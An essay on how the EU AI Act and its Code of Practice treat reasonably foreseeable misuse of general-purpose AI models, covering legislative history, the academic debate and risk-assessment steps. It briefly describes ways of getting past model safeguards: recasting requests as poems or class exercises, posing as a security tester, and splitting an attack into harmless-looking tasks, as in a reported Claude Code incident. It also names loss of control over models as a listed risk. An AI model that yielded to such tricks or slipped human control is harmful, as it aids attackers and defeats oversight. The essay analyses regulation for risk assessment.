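# What misuse counts as reasonably foreseeable for general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act

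## What the AI Act says about foreseeable misuse

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The Act covers both AI systems and general-purpose AI models. An AI system is a working application, such as a program that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many systems. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots. Developers of either may have to anticipate harm, including harm from misuse, but the Act frames that duty quite differently for systems and for models.

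### The product-safety rule and AI systems

Lawmakers took the idea of foreseeable misuse from product safety law, under which a manufacturer cannot design only for customers who follow the instructions. A kitchen chair is meant for sitting, but people predictably stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so the maker has to build a seat that will bear someone's weight on one foot. The maker does not have to design the chair for use as a sled. The EU's 2006 Machinery Directive defined this kind of misuse as use outside the instructions that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The test therefore requires an intended purpose and a departure from it that ordinary behaviour makes likely.

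The AI Act copies this structure for AI systems. The duties fall on the provider, the person or body that develops a system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from this purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems".

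The term matters most in Article 9, which requires risk management for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended (Article 9(2)(a)) and evaluate the risks that may emerge both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse (Article 9(2)(b)). The provider must then take measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. According to Recital 65, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, the provider should review this process regularly and document significant decisions.

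None of this settles what "reasonably" means. Teichmann's *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act* tries to define workable criteria for it. Teichmann focuses on what a reasonable provider ought to predict, given current knowledge of human behaviour and of the setting in which the system will run. This is close to the negligence standard in tort law, except that the provider has to meet it before anyone suffers harm. Teichmann's examples include a busy doctor who relies too heavily on a diagnostic tool, and an operator who runs the tool on patients outside its intended scope. Following a principle from safety engineering, the provider must then keep reducing the risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Because the benchmark is the state of the art, less remaining risk is acceptable as methods improve.

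These criteria work well for careless misuse, but how they apply to malicious misuse is less settled. Teichmann first says that intentional attacks go beyond the foreseeable misuse of typical users, but later calls cyberattacks a form of reasonably foreseeable misuse by third parties. The later view fits Article 3(13) better, because the phrase "human behaviour" is not limited to well-meaning behaviour.

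### A CV screener and a language model

Suppose a provider sells software that ranks applications for warehouse jobs, with instructions that a recruiter should read every file before rejecting anyone. A morning's thought produces most of the foreseeable misuses:

- Recruiters short of time stop reading the low-ranked files and reject them all.
- A client uses the ranking for nurses or accountants, on whose applications the provider never tested it.
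- A client feeds in applications in a language that the training data barely covered.
- A personnel department runs the software on existing staff to choose whom to dismiss.
- Someone connects the score to an automatic rejection email, so that no person ever sees the file.

Applicants who hide keywords in white text are a borderline case, because it is not obvious that they "use" the system. The list is surely incomplete, but it is easy to write because each entry changes one thing about the stated purpose. The provider can also match most entries with a countermeasure, such as a warning, a test on nurses' applications, or a block on bulk rejection.

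A language model that its developer offers to any paying customer has no stated use to vary. One can still list misuses: phishing emails, malware, fake product reviews, exam essays, a stalker's file on a former partner, instructions for growing a pathogen. But these are harmful uses of ordinary abilities. Drafting a phishing email takes much the same skill as drafting a payment reminder, and a security tester may want the same attack code as a thief. Writing the list requires starting from harms and asking whether the model could contribute to them, and the list could always be extended.

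A CV screener built on the language model has a specific purpose, which the model alone lacks. The company that builds the screener is the provider of a high-risk system and must carry out the Article 9 analysis. The model's developer has to do so only if it also provides the screener.

### The rules for general-purpose models

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, proposed in a 2022 draft to extend the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI. The final Act instead gives general-purpose models their own chapter. The Act covers providers that place these models on the EU market, even if they are based outside the EU (Article 2(1)(a), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

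Article 53, the first of the chapter's two tiers, applies in principle to every provider of a general-purpose model. It mainly requires providers to produce technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The documentation must describe the model's intended tasks and any acceptable-use policy. This description is the closest thing in the Act to an intended purpose for a model. Article 53 does not require providers to assess misuse.

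That duty applies only to the upper tier, models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 51 AI Act*, a model belongs there if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes such capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) in total. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) puts the number of models above this threshold at around twenty-five, though it wrongly describes the threshold as a number of operations per second. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. It may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The upper tier therefore depends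 on general capability or impact, and its duties can begin before anyone has foreseen a particular misuse.

*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the duties. Paragraph 1(a) requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". Paragraph 1(b) requires the provider to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether they stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use. The remaining points cover serious incidents and cybersecurity. Providers may rely on the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply.

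The term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" does not appear in Article 55. It would have been an awkward fit, because Article 3(13) defines it for AI systems and by reference to an intended purpose. Foreseeability enters through the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which has several parts:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It must have a significant impact on the Union market.
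- That impact must be due either to the models' reach or to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". The effects may fall on people's health, safety or fundamental rights, on public security, or on society at large.
- It must be capable of spreading at scale across the value chain, the line of companies that build on a model and pass it on.

Under Article 3(13), foreseeability for a high-risk system depends on what people will do with the product, whereas for a model it depends on the effect. A developer may not foresee that users will get past its safeguards by, say, phrasing a forbidden request as a poem. But if the result is help with an attack on a hospital network, that effect may still have been foreseeable.

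The drafters plainly considered misuse, including malicious misuse. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists "conditions of misuse" and "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk. It also mentions "potential intentional misuse", lowered barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offensive cyber capabilities.

### How far the duty reaches

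Article 55(1)(b) is open to three readings, and they differ on how much misuse a provider has to consider.

On the narrowest reading, only foreseeable effects count. "Systemic risk" is a defined term, and if its definition is substituted into Article 55(1)(b), the duty covers possible risks with actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects. Developers would then have no duty to assess effects that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. This reading is fair to developers and fits the Act's background in product safety, but it leaves out the definition's words about reach. Recital 110 also introduces foreseeable effects with the phrase "include, but are not limited to", and one item in its opening list, the dissemination of illegal, false or discriminatory content, has no foreseeability qualifier. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding, so this wording supports a broader reading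 without proving it.

On a wider reading, the word "possible" in "possible systemic risks" requires a provider to examine remote scenarios, such as an amateur using the model to build a weapon that no amateur has ever built, even where nobody could reasonably expect them. This reading relies on the contrast with Article 9(2)(a), which refers to "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks", because lawyers usually presume that different words in one statute carry different meanings. But "possible" modifies "systemic risks", and an adjective cannot easily enlarge the definition of the noun it modifies. The drafters also used the word loosely. In *Recital 65*, on high-risk systems, "possible risks" from a system's environment are a subset of the known and reasonably foreseeable ones.

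The word can still affect how sure a provider must be of a risk before it has to act. A provider that doubts whether its model could help write malware cannot dismiss the risk because of that doubt. The risk is possible, so the provider has to check, for example through adversarial testing under Article 55(1)(a). This more modest version of the wider reading seems right. It also places a real constraint on providers, because they can hardly plead that they did not foresee something that state-of-the-art testing would have shown.

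On the remaining reading, a risk can apparently qualify through the models' reach alone, with no need to show that anyone could have foreseen the effects, because Article 3(65) joins reach and negative effects with "or". Recital 111, as reproduced by Hannes Snellman, supports this reading, which says a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The reading is grammatically sound, but the Act limits it in two ways. The risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities, which excludes a popular model with modest abilities unless the Commission designates it as equivalent. Article 3(2) also defines risk, throughout the Act, as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and since wide use is not itself a harm, someone still has to describe the harm before a provider can assess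 it.

Reach could matter when a model's effects are disputed. Researchers may disagree about whether persuasive chatbots can shift an election, and a provider could argue that no such effect is reasonably foreseeable. But the number of people using the chatbot is much easier to establish, so under the reach reading the provider would still have to assess the risk.

The text does not strictly limit providers to considering foreseeable harms, but in practice foreseeability will often be the limit, since nobody can test for a harm that nobody has thought of. Much therefore depends on who identifies the risks, and the main criticism from Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, concerns this dependence. Carey argues that systemic risk stands in for uncertainty about what the models might do, and that the Act turns this uncertainty into a flexible legal category without resolving it. As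 a result, the companies that create the risks largely decide which ones to examine, because they have the technical expertise, and Carey expects them to favour those they can measure. Foreseeability also depends on current scientific knowledge. Carey borrows an example from EU fishing law, where rules on net mesh protected small fish until experts came to think that removing the large ones damaged the breeding stock.

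Carey's argument is strongest on circularity. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, without saying what harm the law is meant to prevent. The complaint that the compute threshold gives no substantive guidance is overstated, because a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Delegation is common in risk regulation, as Carey concedes, and Article 9 also leaves the first list of misuses to the provider. But a high-risk system has an intended purpose that a regulator can check that list against.

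Carey also describes a gap between models and systems. An ordinary chatbot built on a systemic-risk model is usually not a high-risk system, so its provider does not have to do an Article 9 analysis. For many everyday applications, this leaves the model's developer as the only company in the chain with a general duty to assess misuse.

### The 2026 amendments

The first set of amendments to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It does not change the wording of any of the central provisions. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends Article 3 only on safety components and company sizes, and does not amend Articles 9, 51 or 55.

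Article 9, which contains the main duty based on the defined term "reasonably foreseeable misuse", was due to apply from August 2026. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The duty to assess systemic risk under Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025.

The Omnibus also uses that term in an addition to Article 5. From 2 December 2026, the addition prohibits certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose. It also covers systems made for something else, if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, "taking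 into account reasonably foreseeable misuse". A general image generator can therefore fall under the ban whatever its provider says it is for. Unlike Article 55, the ban names the forbidden outputs, so the provider has to foresee only how people might obtain them.

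## Whether a developer can foresee the misuse of a model with no set purpose

Before the AI Act had any rules for versatile models, lawyers were already arguing about what the developers of such models can foresee. The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 tied its duties to high-risk uses, so they mostly did not apply to the developer of a model with no particular use. The Council and the European Parliament each tried to close this gap, and their drafts raised the question of how anyone can analyse the risks of a product that people might use for almost anything.

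Articles 4a to 4c of the Council's December 2022 draft, as *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) summarises them, extended the existing high-risk requirements to any general-purpose AI that "may" serve as a high-risk system, even if another company would later fine-tune it (train it further on new data). The Commission could later adapt those requirements to general-purpose AI. Under Article 4c, a provider was exempt if it explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions, did so in good faith, and had no sufficient reason to think that anyone might misuse the system.

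### The case against asking developers

Hacker, Engel and Mauer argued in *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models* (2023) that no developer could comply with this. Their argument starts from the models' versatility, a point Hacker and Engel had already made with Theresa List in *Understanding and Regulating ChatGPT, and Other Large Generative AI Models* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A large language model has so many possible uses that at least one, such as ranking job candidates or drafting letters to hospital patients, will practically always be high-risk. The Council's rule would therefore cover virtually every large model. The exception in Article 4c would rarely help, because a developer that knows its model is almost certain to have high-risk uses cannot exclude them in good faith.

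The developer would then have to carry out a full risk analysis for all the high-risk uses. This would mean analysing the risks of "every single, possible application" to health, safety and all fundamental rights, according to the paper's conference version, quoted in Hacker's *Expert Testimony on Generative AI* (2023), written for a hearing in the German parliament. The developer would also have to test performance, robustness and cybersecurity for each application. For the CV screener, the developer of the underlying model would have to work out how recruiters might misuse a ranking tool that nobody has built yet, and do the same for credit scoring, medicine and law enforcement.

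Such an analysis could only be hypothetical. Whether recruiters stop reading the low-ranked files depends on their workload, their instructions and the screen layout, and none of these exist yet when the developer does the analysis. The right countermeasure often depends on the same details. Many of the imagined uses will also never appear, because they make no economic, political or strategic sense, so the work on them would be wasted.

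Hacker and colleagues thought the cost of complying would be almost prohibitive, and that only companies the size of Google could afford it. Open-source developers would have faced the same duties. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, came out of a research project at LMU Munich, but the draft Act's research exemption would arguably have stopped applying once the model was public. Proposed liability rules would also have made it easier to sue a developer that had breached the Act.

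The Council's draft probably required less than an analysis of every possible use, since the passage that Hacker and colleagues quote refers only to the "known and foreseeable risks most likely to occur". If the draft did require an analysis of every possible use, the argument is hard to fault. The Commission could also have reduced the requirements, but a developer planning a release could hardly rely on adaptations that had not yet been written.

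*Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* makes a related point against the Parliament's drafts. A parent who asks a language model to write a birthday invitation endangers nobody, but a rule that treats the model itself as high-risk does not account for such harmless uses. Hacker and colleagues accepted that people can misuse a model's output for harmful speech and acts, as they can almost any technology, but considered this the exception.

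Hacker and colleagues still wanted regulation, but mostly of how models are used. A company that uses a model to score résumés would have the risk-management duties for that use. They compared this to product safety law, under which screws must meet aerospace standards if they go into a spaceship but not if a DIY shop sells them for general use. Since the company scoring résumés cannot see how the model was trained, the law would compel developers and deployers (the businesses that adapt a model for a particular use) to cooperate. To protect trade secrets, they suggested borrowing from US pre-trial discovery, the procedure by which the parties to a lawsuit obtain evidence from each other. Professional users would have to disclose which of their published content a model had generated, but a parent using a model for a birthday invitation would not.

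The version for the 2023 FAccT conference, a computer science meeting on fairness and accountability, kept this central argument. It added a reply to the Parliament's text of May 2023 and arranged the proposed duties in three layers: minimum standards for all large models, high-risk rules for high-risk uses, and rules on cooperation between companies. The minimum standards gave developers duties on training data, transparency, cybersecurity, sustainability and content moderation, while formal risk assessment remained tied to the specific use.

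The content moderation duty that Hacker and colleagues proposed complicates the claim that developers cannot anticipate misuse. Users and registered "trusted flaggers" would report prompts that produce harmful output. The developer's or deployer's engineers would then have to block that output and look for easy workarounds that malicious actors were likely to try. Someone who can search for likely workarounds can foresee some misuse. Hacker and colleagues objected to analysing every use in advance, but their proposal assumes that developers can anticipate at least one broad kind of abuse.

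Parts of the industry also opposed duties on models, though mostly on grounds of cost. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models (roughly, the general-purpose models of the final Act), records that the French developer Mistral AI complained loudly about the compliance burden. Other developers argued against a two-tiered regime through the trade association DigitalEurope. But the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized companies, wanted requirements on foundation models. Its position somewhat weakens the argument about competition. Such duties burden a small company that trains its own model, but they may help one that builds on another company's model, because the supplier does more of the compliance work.

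### The case for duties on developers

Critics on the other side attacked the Council's exception for the opposite reason. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) called it a dangerous loophole because a large company could write "not for high-risk use" in its documentation and leave the responsibility to smaller firms that lacked the resources and access to deal with the risks. They compared such disclaimers to privacy notices, which people click through without learning much. According to the AI Now Institute, which coordinated the policy brief, more than fifty people and organisations signed it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) also asked legislators to drop the exception.

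Hacker and colleagues thought that almost no developer could use the exception, while the brief's signatories feared that every developer would. The wording better supports Hacker and colleagues, because the developer of a popular chatbot plainly has reason to think that someone may misuse it. But a regulator would have had to show this for each developer, and until then the developer's disclaimer would probably have exempted it.

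Developers make choices about data and design that nobody further along the supply chain can undo, according to the brief. A model may produce hate speech because of its training data, or reproduce phone numbers and medical documents that it has memorised. A company that builds a CV screener on the model usually cannot inspect the training data or find out what the developer failed to test. The developer can do both, and it earns money from the screener. Gebru and colleagues conclude that developers should carry out checks before release whether or not they know how the model will be used.

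This is persuasive about defects but less so about misuse. A model that gives a stranger's phone number to an honest user is faulty, even though no one has misused it. Hacker and colleagues also wanted developers to deal with biased training data, so the two sides were closer on defects than their rhetoric suggested. The brief has little more than a sentence on misuse. Gebru and colleagues concede that it may be difficult for anyone to imagine all the uses of a model, but they say that developers and regulators can still identify "vectors of risk" in advance. They do not define the phrase, but it suggests a way to foresee harm without listing uses.

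The economic argument for acting early is more developed. It rests on the principle that the law should place the duty to prevent a harm on the party that can do so at the lowest cost, known as the least-cost avoider. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg (2025) apply this principle to models that only write code. The Commission had suggested that such models were too narrow to count as general-purpose. Hacker and Holweg disagree, because code runs in hospitals, banks and weapons systems, and the companies that build on such a model often know little about its design or limitations. If the law covers the model, one developer has to act instead of many downstream businesses.

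Suppose a coding model writes password-stealing software whenever someone calls the request a class exercise. The developer can fix this by retraining the model once. If it doesn't, each of the thousand companies using the model needs its own filter, and thieves will find the company with the weakest one.

The principle does not always assign responsibility to the developer. If recruiters misuse a ranking tool, the tool's vendor can prevent this more cheaply than the developer of the underlying model, because the vendor decides what recruiters see on the screen. The principle also compares the parties' costs but not their knowledge, and a developer cannot prevent a harm cheaply if it does not know the harm is possible.

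The argument for placing duties on developers is hardest to rebut when misuse is deliberate. A proposal that relies on deployers depends on there being a responsible company at the end of the chain, but here the person at the end may be the wrongdoer, and someone planning a fraud will not carry out a risk analysis first. The comparison with screws fails for the same reason. An aircraft manufacturer wants strong screws and will pay to test them, whereas a buyer who wants malware has no interest in checking that the model is safe.

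### What changed in Hacker's position

Hacker has argued both sides of this debate, and the shift came well before 2025. In January 2023 Hacker, Engel and List defended duties on deployers as a way to avoid "prohibitive and inefficient regulation" of the model at its source. On 13 December 2023, Hacker wrote in a Verfassungsblog post that suitable regulation of foundation models was economically efficient, because it is better to fix an error once at the source than in a thousand deployments. The post also called for mandatory red teaming of all foundation models. In red teaming, a developer looks for misuse before anyone reports it, by deliberately trying to make the model produce illegal content. The conference paper had relied mainly on users' reports, with audits for the most widely used models.

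Hacker and Holweg still say that the original developer generally cannot be liable for risks that arise solely from how someone applies the model, with exceptions that include inadequate warnings and foreseeable misuse. They also still want whoever adapts a model to test it for its new setting. The later work does not revive the analysis of every possible use, which the 2023 paper rejected. Hacker and Holweg use the least-cost-avoider argument to decide which models count as general-purpose, which leaves open how much misuse the developers of those models have to foresee.

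### Foreseeing uses and foreseeing harms

Both sides could have avoided much of this dispute by separating the task of foreseeing every use of a model from that of foreseeing the kinds of severe harm it could contribute to. The first means listing the products, settings and people involved, while the second means testing what the model can do.

To assess the risk of an attack on a hospital's computer network, the developer first works out what an attacker would need to be able to do, such as find a flaw in the hospital's software, write code that exploits it and move through the network undetected. It then tests whether the model can do these things, including when testers try to get around its safeguards. Finally, it estimates how much the model adds to what an attacker could do without it. The developer can do this without knowing whether the attacker will use a chatbot, a coding assistant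 or some product that does not exist yet. If two hundred companies might build on the model, the developer can test that one model for hacking ability instead of analysing two hundred products, most of them hypothetical.

The 2023 argument only partly holds once the duty is to foresee harms in this way. Its claim that a versatile model will end up in some risky use is still right, but that is now a reason to think misuse is foreseeable. If a developer cannot exclude such uses in good faith because it knows they will happen, it can foresee misuse in general terms, even though it cannot name the user or the product.

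The objection that the analysis is hypothetical is much weaker because developers can test a model before release and observe what it can do. The objection still partly holds, because tests cannot show how many people will attempt an attack or what safeguards a future product will have. Testing therefore gives better evidence of how severe the harm could be than of how likely it is.

The number of possible uses no longer affects cost much. But good tests for dangerous abilities still need specialists, and a small open-source project may not have any. The worry about competition therefore still applies to any rule that covers developers of every size.

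The most defensible claim is that some risks depend on the setting. Capability tests are informative when a harm requires an ability that few models have. Fake product reviews and harassing messages require only fluent writing, which any decent language model can produce, so the developer learns almost nothing by testing for it. Whether a ranking tool discriminates against nurses from abroad also depends heavily on the tool and the employer. The companies closest to the use will often know more about such harms than the developer.

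The tests are also a weak point. Gebru and colleagues warned in 2023 that there was no stable state of the art for evaluating general-purpose AI, and that a law built on narrow benchmarks could turn evaluation into a box-ticking exercise. A developer that tests badly can honestly report that it foresaw no misuse. Someone must also choose which harms to test for, so Carey's objection that companies will favour the risks they can measure applies here too.

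In testimony of May 2023, Hacker wrote that developers were arguably not well placed to assess systemic risks, and that the AI Office, national regulators or specialised non-profits might do it instead. Outside assessment makes sense for choosing which harms to consider and judging their effects on, say, elections or employment. It makes less sense for testing, because before release the developer is usually the only one with full access to the model, and only the developer can change it.

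### What the legislators chose

Article 28b of the Parliament's position, adopted in June 2023, would have required developers of all foundation models to assess and mitigate "reasonably foreseeable risks" with the help of independent experts. The risks included those to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Under product safety law, foreseeable misuse depends on a product's intended purpose, but Article 28b dropped that link.

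Hacker called the requirement to assess foreseeable risks "tantamount to classifying foundation models as high-risk per se" and repeated the objection about hypothetical risks. This overstates the requirement, which did not oblige developers to analyse every high-risk use. They could have met much of it by testing for kinds of harm. The complaint about the burden was fairer, because the article covered every foundation model, however modest, and it is hard to say what test would show that a model endangers the rule of law.

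By the autumn, the Parliament and Spain, which then held the Council presidency, were proposing stricter rules, including red teaming before release, only for "high-impact" foundation models. Negotiations stalled on 10 November when Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for foundation models, according to a Verfassungsblog post of 5 December 2023. Stanford CRFM quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as saying that exempting these models went "completely against the European values of protecting the public". Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) describes the outcome as a move from "high" to "systemic" risk.

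The final Act adopts part of each camp's position. The high-risk duties remain with the providers of specific systems, which is close to what Hacker, Engel and Mauer had proposed, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the duties on models as conceptually distinct from them. But Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks themselves, which Hacker had thought they were poorly placed to do, and a disclaimer does not release them from this duty. The duty covers only models with systemic risk, which avoids most of the cost problem, because a company that can pay for a training run above the compute threshold can probably pay for the tests.

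The duty does not cover models below that tier, even those that are widely used and easy to misuse for harassment or fraud. In the December 2023 post, Hacker called the lack of a comprehensive safety framework for all foundation models the Act's first "glaring omission".

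## Which misuses the Code of Practice requires developers to consider

Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess systemic risks but does not list them. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice lists at least some of them, though only companies that sign the Code have to follow it. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led nine months of drafting, which produced three drafts and then the final text on 10 July 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects these developers to test their models against foreseeable harms.

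### How developers find the risks

Under Measure 2.1, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, every signatory must assess four "specified" risks, whatever its model is like:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model helps someone to carry out an attack or cause an accident, for example by making a weapon easier to build.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
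- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for example by finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Loss of control is the odd one out, because it can happen without any user doing anything wrong.

The signatory must also search for other risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives about a dozen examples to draw on, including major accidents, discrimination, threats to democratic processes and the concentration of power. The signatory must take into account past incidents, near misses and any information the AI Office has given it. It then examines the nature and possible sources of each candidate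 risk. The listed sources include the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors who might misuse the model.

A candidate risk counts as systemic only if it has three essential characteristics, which the Code takes from the Act's definition: it is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact can spread at scale. The signatory itself judges whether a risk has these characteristics.

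For each risk that remains, Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" risk scenarios, meaning descriptions of how the risk might materialise. It leaves their number and detail to the developer. The choice of scenario affects how demanding the tests must be, because Appendix 3.2 requires testers to at least match the ability of the scenario's "misuse actors" to get the most out of the model. Fairly simple tests will do for a scenario about an amateur, but for one about a criminal gang with its own programmers, testers have to give the model the tools and the number of attempts that such a gang could manage.

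### Where the Code uses "reasonably foreseeable"

The Code's glossary does not define "reasonably foreseeable". Definitions in Article 3 of the Act prevail, but that article defines only the longer term "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and only for AI systems.

The Code mostly uses "reasonably foreseeable" for things other than misuse. Developers should consider, "as reasonably foreseeable", the software that others may build the model into. They must estimate when they reasonably foresee reaching the next level of dangerous capability. They must also tell the AI Office which reasonably foreseeable conditions would invalidate their case for releasing the model.

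Foreseeability has a more direct effect in Appendix 2.2, which lets a developer skip independent testing of a new model for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the developer does not "reasonably foresee any materially different systemic risk scenario", so a developer that foresees fewer scenarios can skip testing more easily. The other conditions limit this, since the new model must also score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.

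The Code's three essential characteristics leave out the Act's phrase "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". The omission may not mean much, because signatories must read the appendix in light of the Act's definition in cases of doubt. But it is consistent with the rest of the Code's procedure, under which a signatory cannot drop cyber offence from its assessment by arguing that nobody could have foreseen an attack, and the harder question is usually which attacks to consider.

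### The cyber risk, step by step

For the attack on a hospital network, the developer might write a scenario in which a small gang can buy stolen passwords but cannot write its own attack code. The gang uses the model to break into a dozen hospitals that run the same remote-access software, then encrypts their records and demands a ransom.

The developer first gathers information that does not depend on its own model, such as records of past ransomware attacks and the abilities of rival models (Measure 3.1). It then tests the model (Measure 3.2). The testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because if the model refuses every request, they learn little about what it could do for someone who gets past the refusals. They also need enough time, and Appendix 3.4 gives at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

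Next, the developer works out how the model's abilities would contribute to an attack (Measure 3.3). If the model finds flaws easily but navigates the network poorly, the gang still needs a skilled member. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is (Measure 3.4), which can be as rough as "unlikely" and "high". Finally, it compares the result with capability tiers it has defined itself, adding a safety margin in case the tests understated the model's abilities (Measure 4.1).

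If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead, for example by filtering requests or limiting access to vetted customers. The developer must also monitor the model after release. If the model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer must report this to the AI Office within five days of learning of the model's involvement.

A developer that wrote only about the teenager could run weaker tests and honestly report a lower risk. The Code partly guards against this by also requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which may reveal an attack nobody had written down.

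How much developers can foresee in practice is partly an empirical question. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers told the model that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Although Anthropic could hardly have predicted which organisations the group would choose, posing as a security tester is an obvious trick because real testers make the same requests.

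### The dispute over the list

The list of risks that every developer of a systemic-risk model must assess was once longer, and in the first draft it included large-scale discrimination. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cut the compulsory risks to the present four. It moved discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights to a second list, from which developers could select further risks to assess.

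In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act told the Commission that it was dangerous and undemocratic to make the assessment of these risks voluntary. They argued that a code of practice should not narrow a law the legislators had agreed. The campaign group Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process that month, complaining that the draft did nothing concrete to protect access to reliable information. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, criticised the code's treatment of fundamental rights.

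These critics had a good textual argument, because Article 3(65) names fundamental rights and society as a whole alongside public health and security, without ranking them. The Code cannot formally change Article 55, but companies can follow the Code to show that they comply with the article, so a risk missing from the Code is likely to get less attention.

The final text partly answers the objection. Signatories "will" compile a list of risks based on all five types, and they "will draw upon" the examples, which include discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression, so they have to look for these risks. Once a developer identifies a risk to fundamental rights as systemic, it has to write scenarios and run tests as it would for cyber offence. But the developer can still conclude that a particular risk is not systemic, which it cannot do for the four specified risks. It also has more freedom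 to decide how much of a risk outside those four is acceptable, because it may replace capability tiers with other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

The chairs and vice-chairs defended a narrow scope in a statement published with the chapter. They had drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. In their view, the Act defines a systemic risk chiefly as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. They asked the Commission to state that the duties cover only such risks, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's compute threshold within a few years.

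This is a reasonable account of why biological weapons are on the list and ordinary discrimination is not. A recruiter can use a program much older than frontier models to discriminate against applicants from abroad. The argument works less well for harmful manipulation, since modest models can also write persuasive lies. The Code deals with this by focusing on large populations, high-stakes decision-makers and significantly enhanced abilities. But large-scale discrimination could be described in similar terms, for example when one model screens applicants for thousands of employers, so the line between the two looks partly like a compromise.

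The companies' public objections to the Code were mostly about matters other than misuse. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed, but worried that the Code might depart from EU copyright law, slow approvals and expose trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI also signed. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter and criticised other parts of the Code, particularly on copyright. Meta must still comply with Article 55, but it has to show compliance in some other way.

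### Sexual images made without consent

Fake sexual images of real people are probably the hardest case for the Code. Anyone who releases a capable image generator can foresee that some users will try to make nude images of a classmate or a politician. The Code lists non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material as examples, but not as specified risks. A developer could argue that small, freely available image models already produce such pictures, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. If that is right, the developer does not have to treat this misuse as a systemic risk, even though it is foreseeable.

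The harm is widespread. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. It found search results linking 46 women, about one in six of the female members, and four men to deepfake pornography. Some of the content behind those results may have disappeared or never existed. Live manipulated images turned up for eight members, all of them women. For another 22 members, the search found pages with a link to a "nudifier" app beside their biography or portrait.

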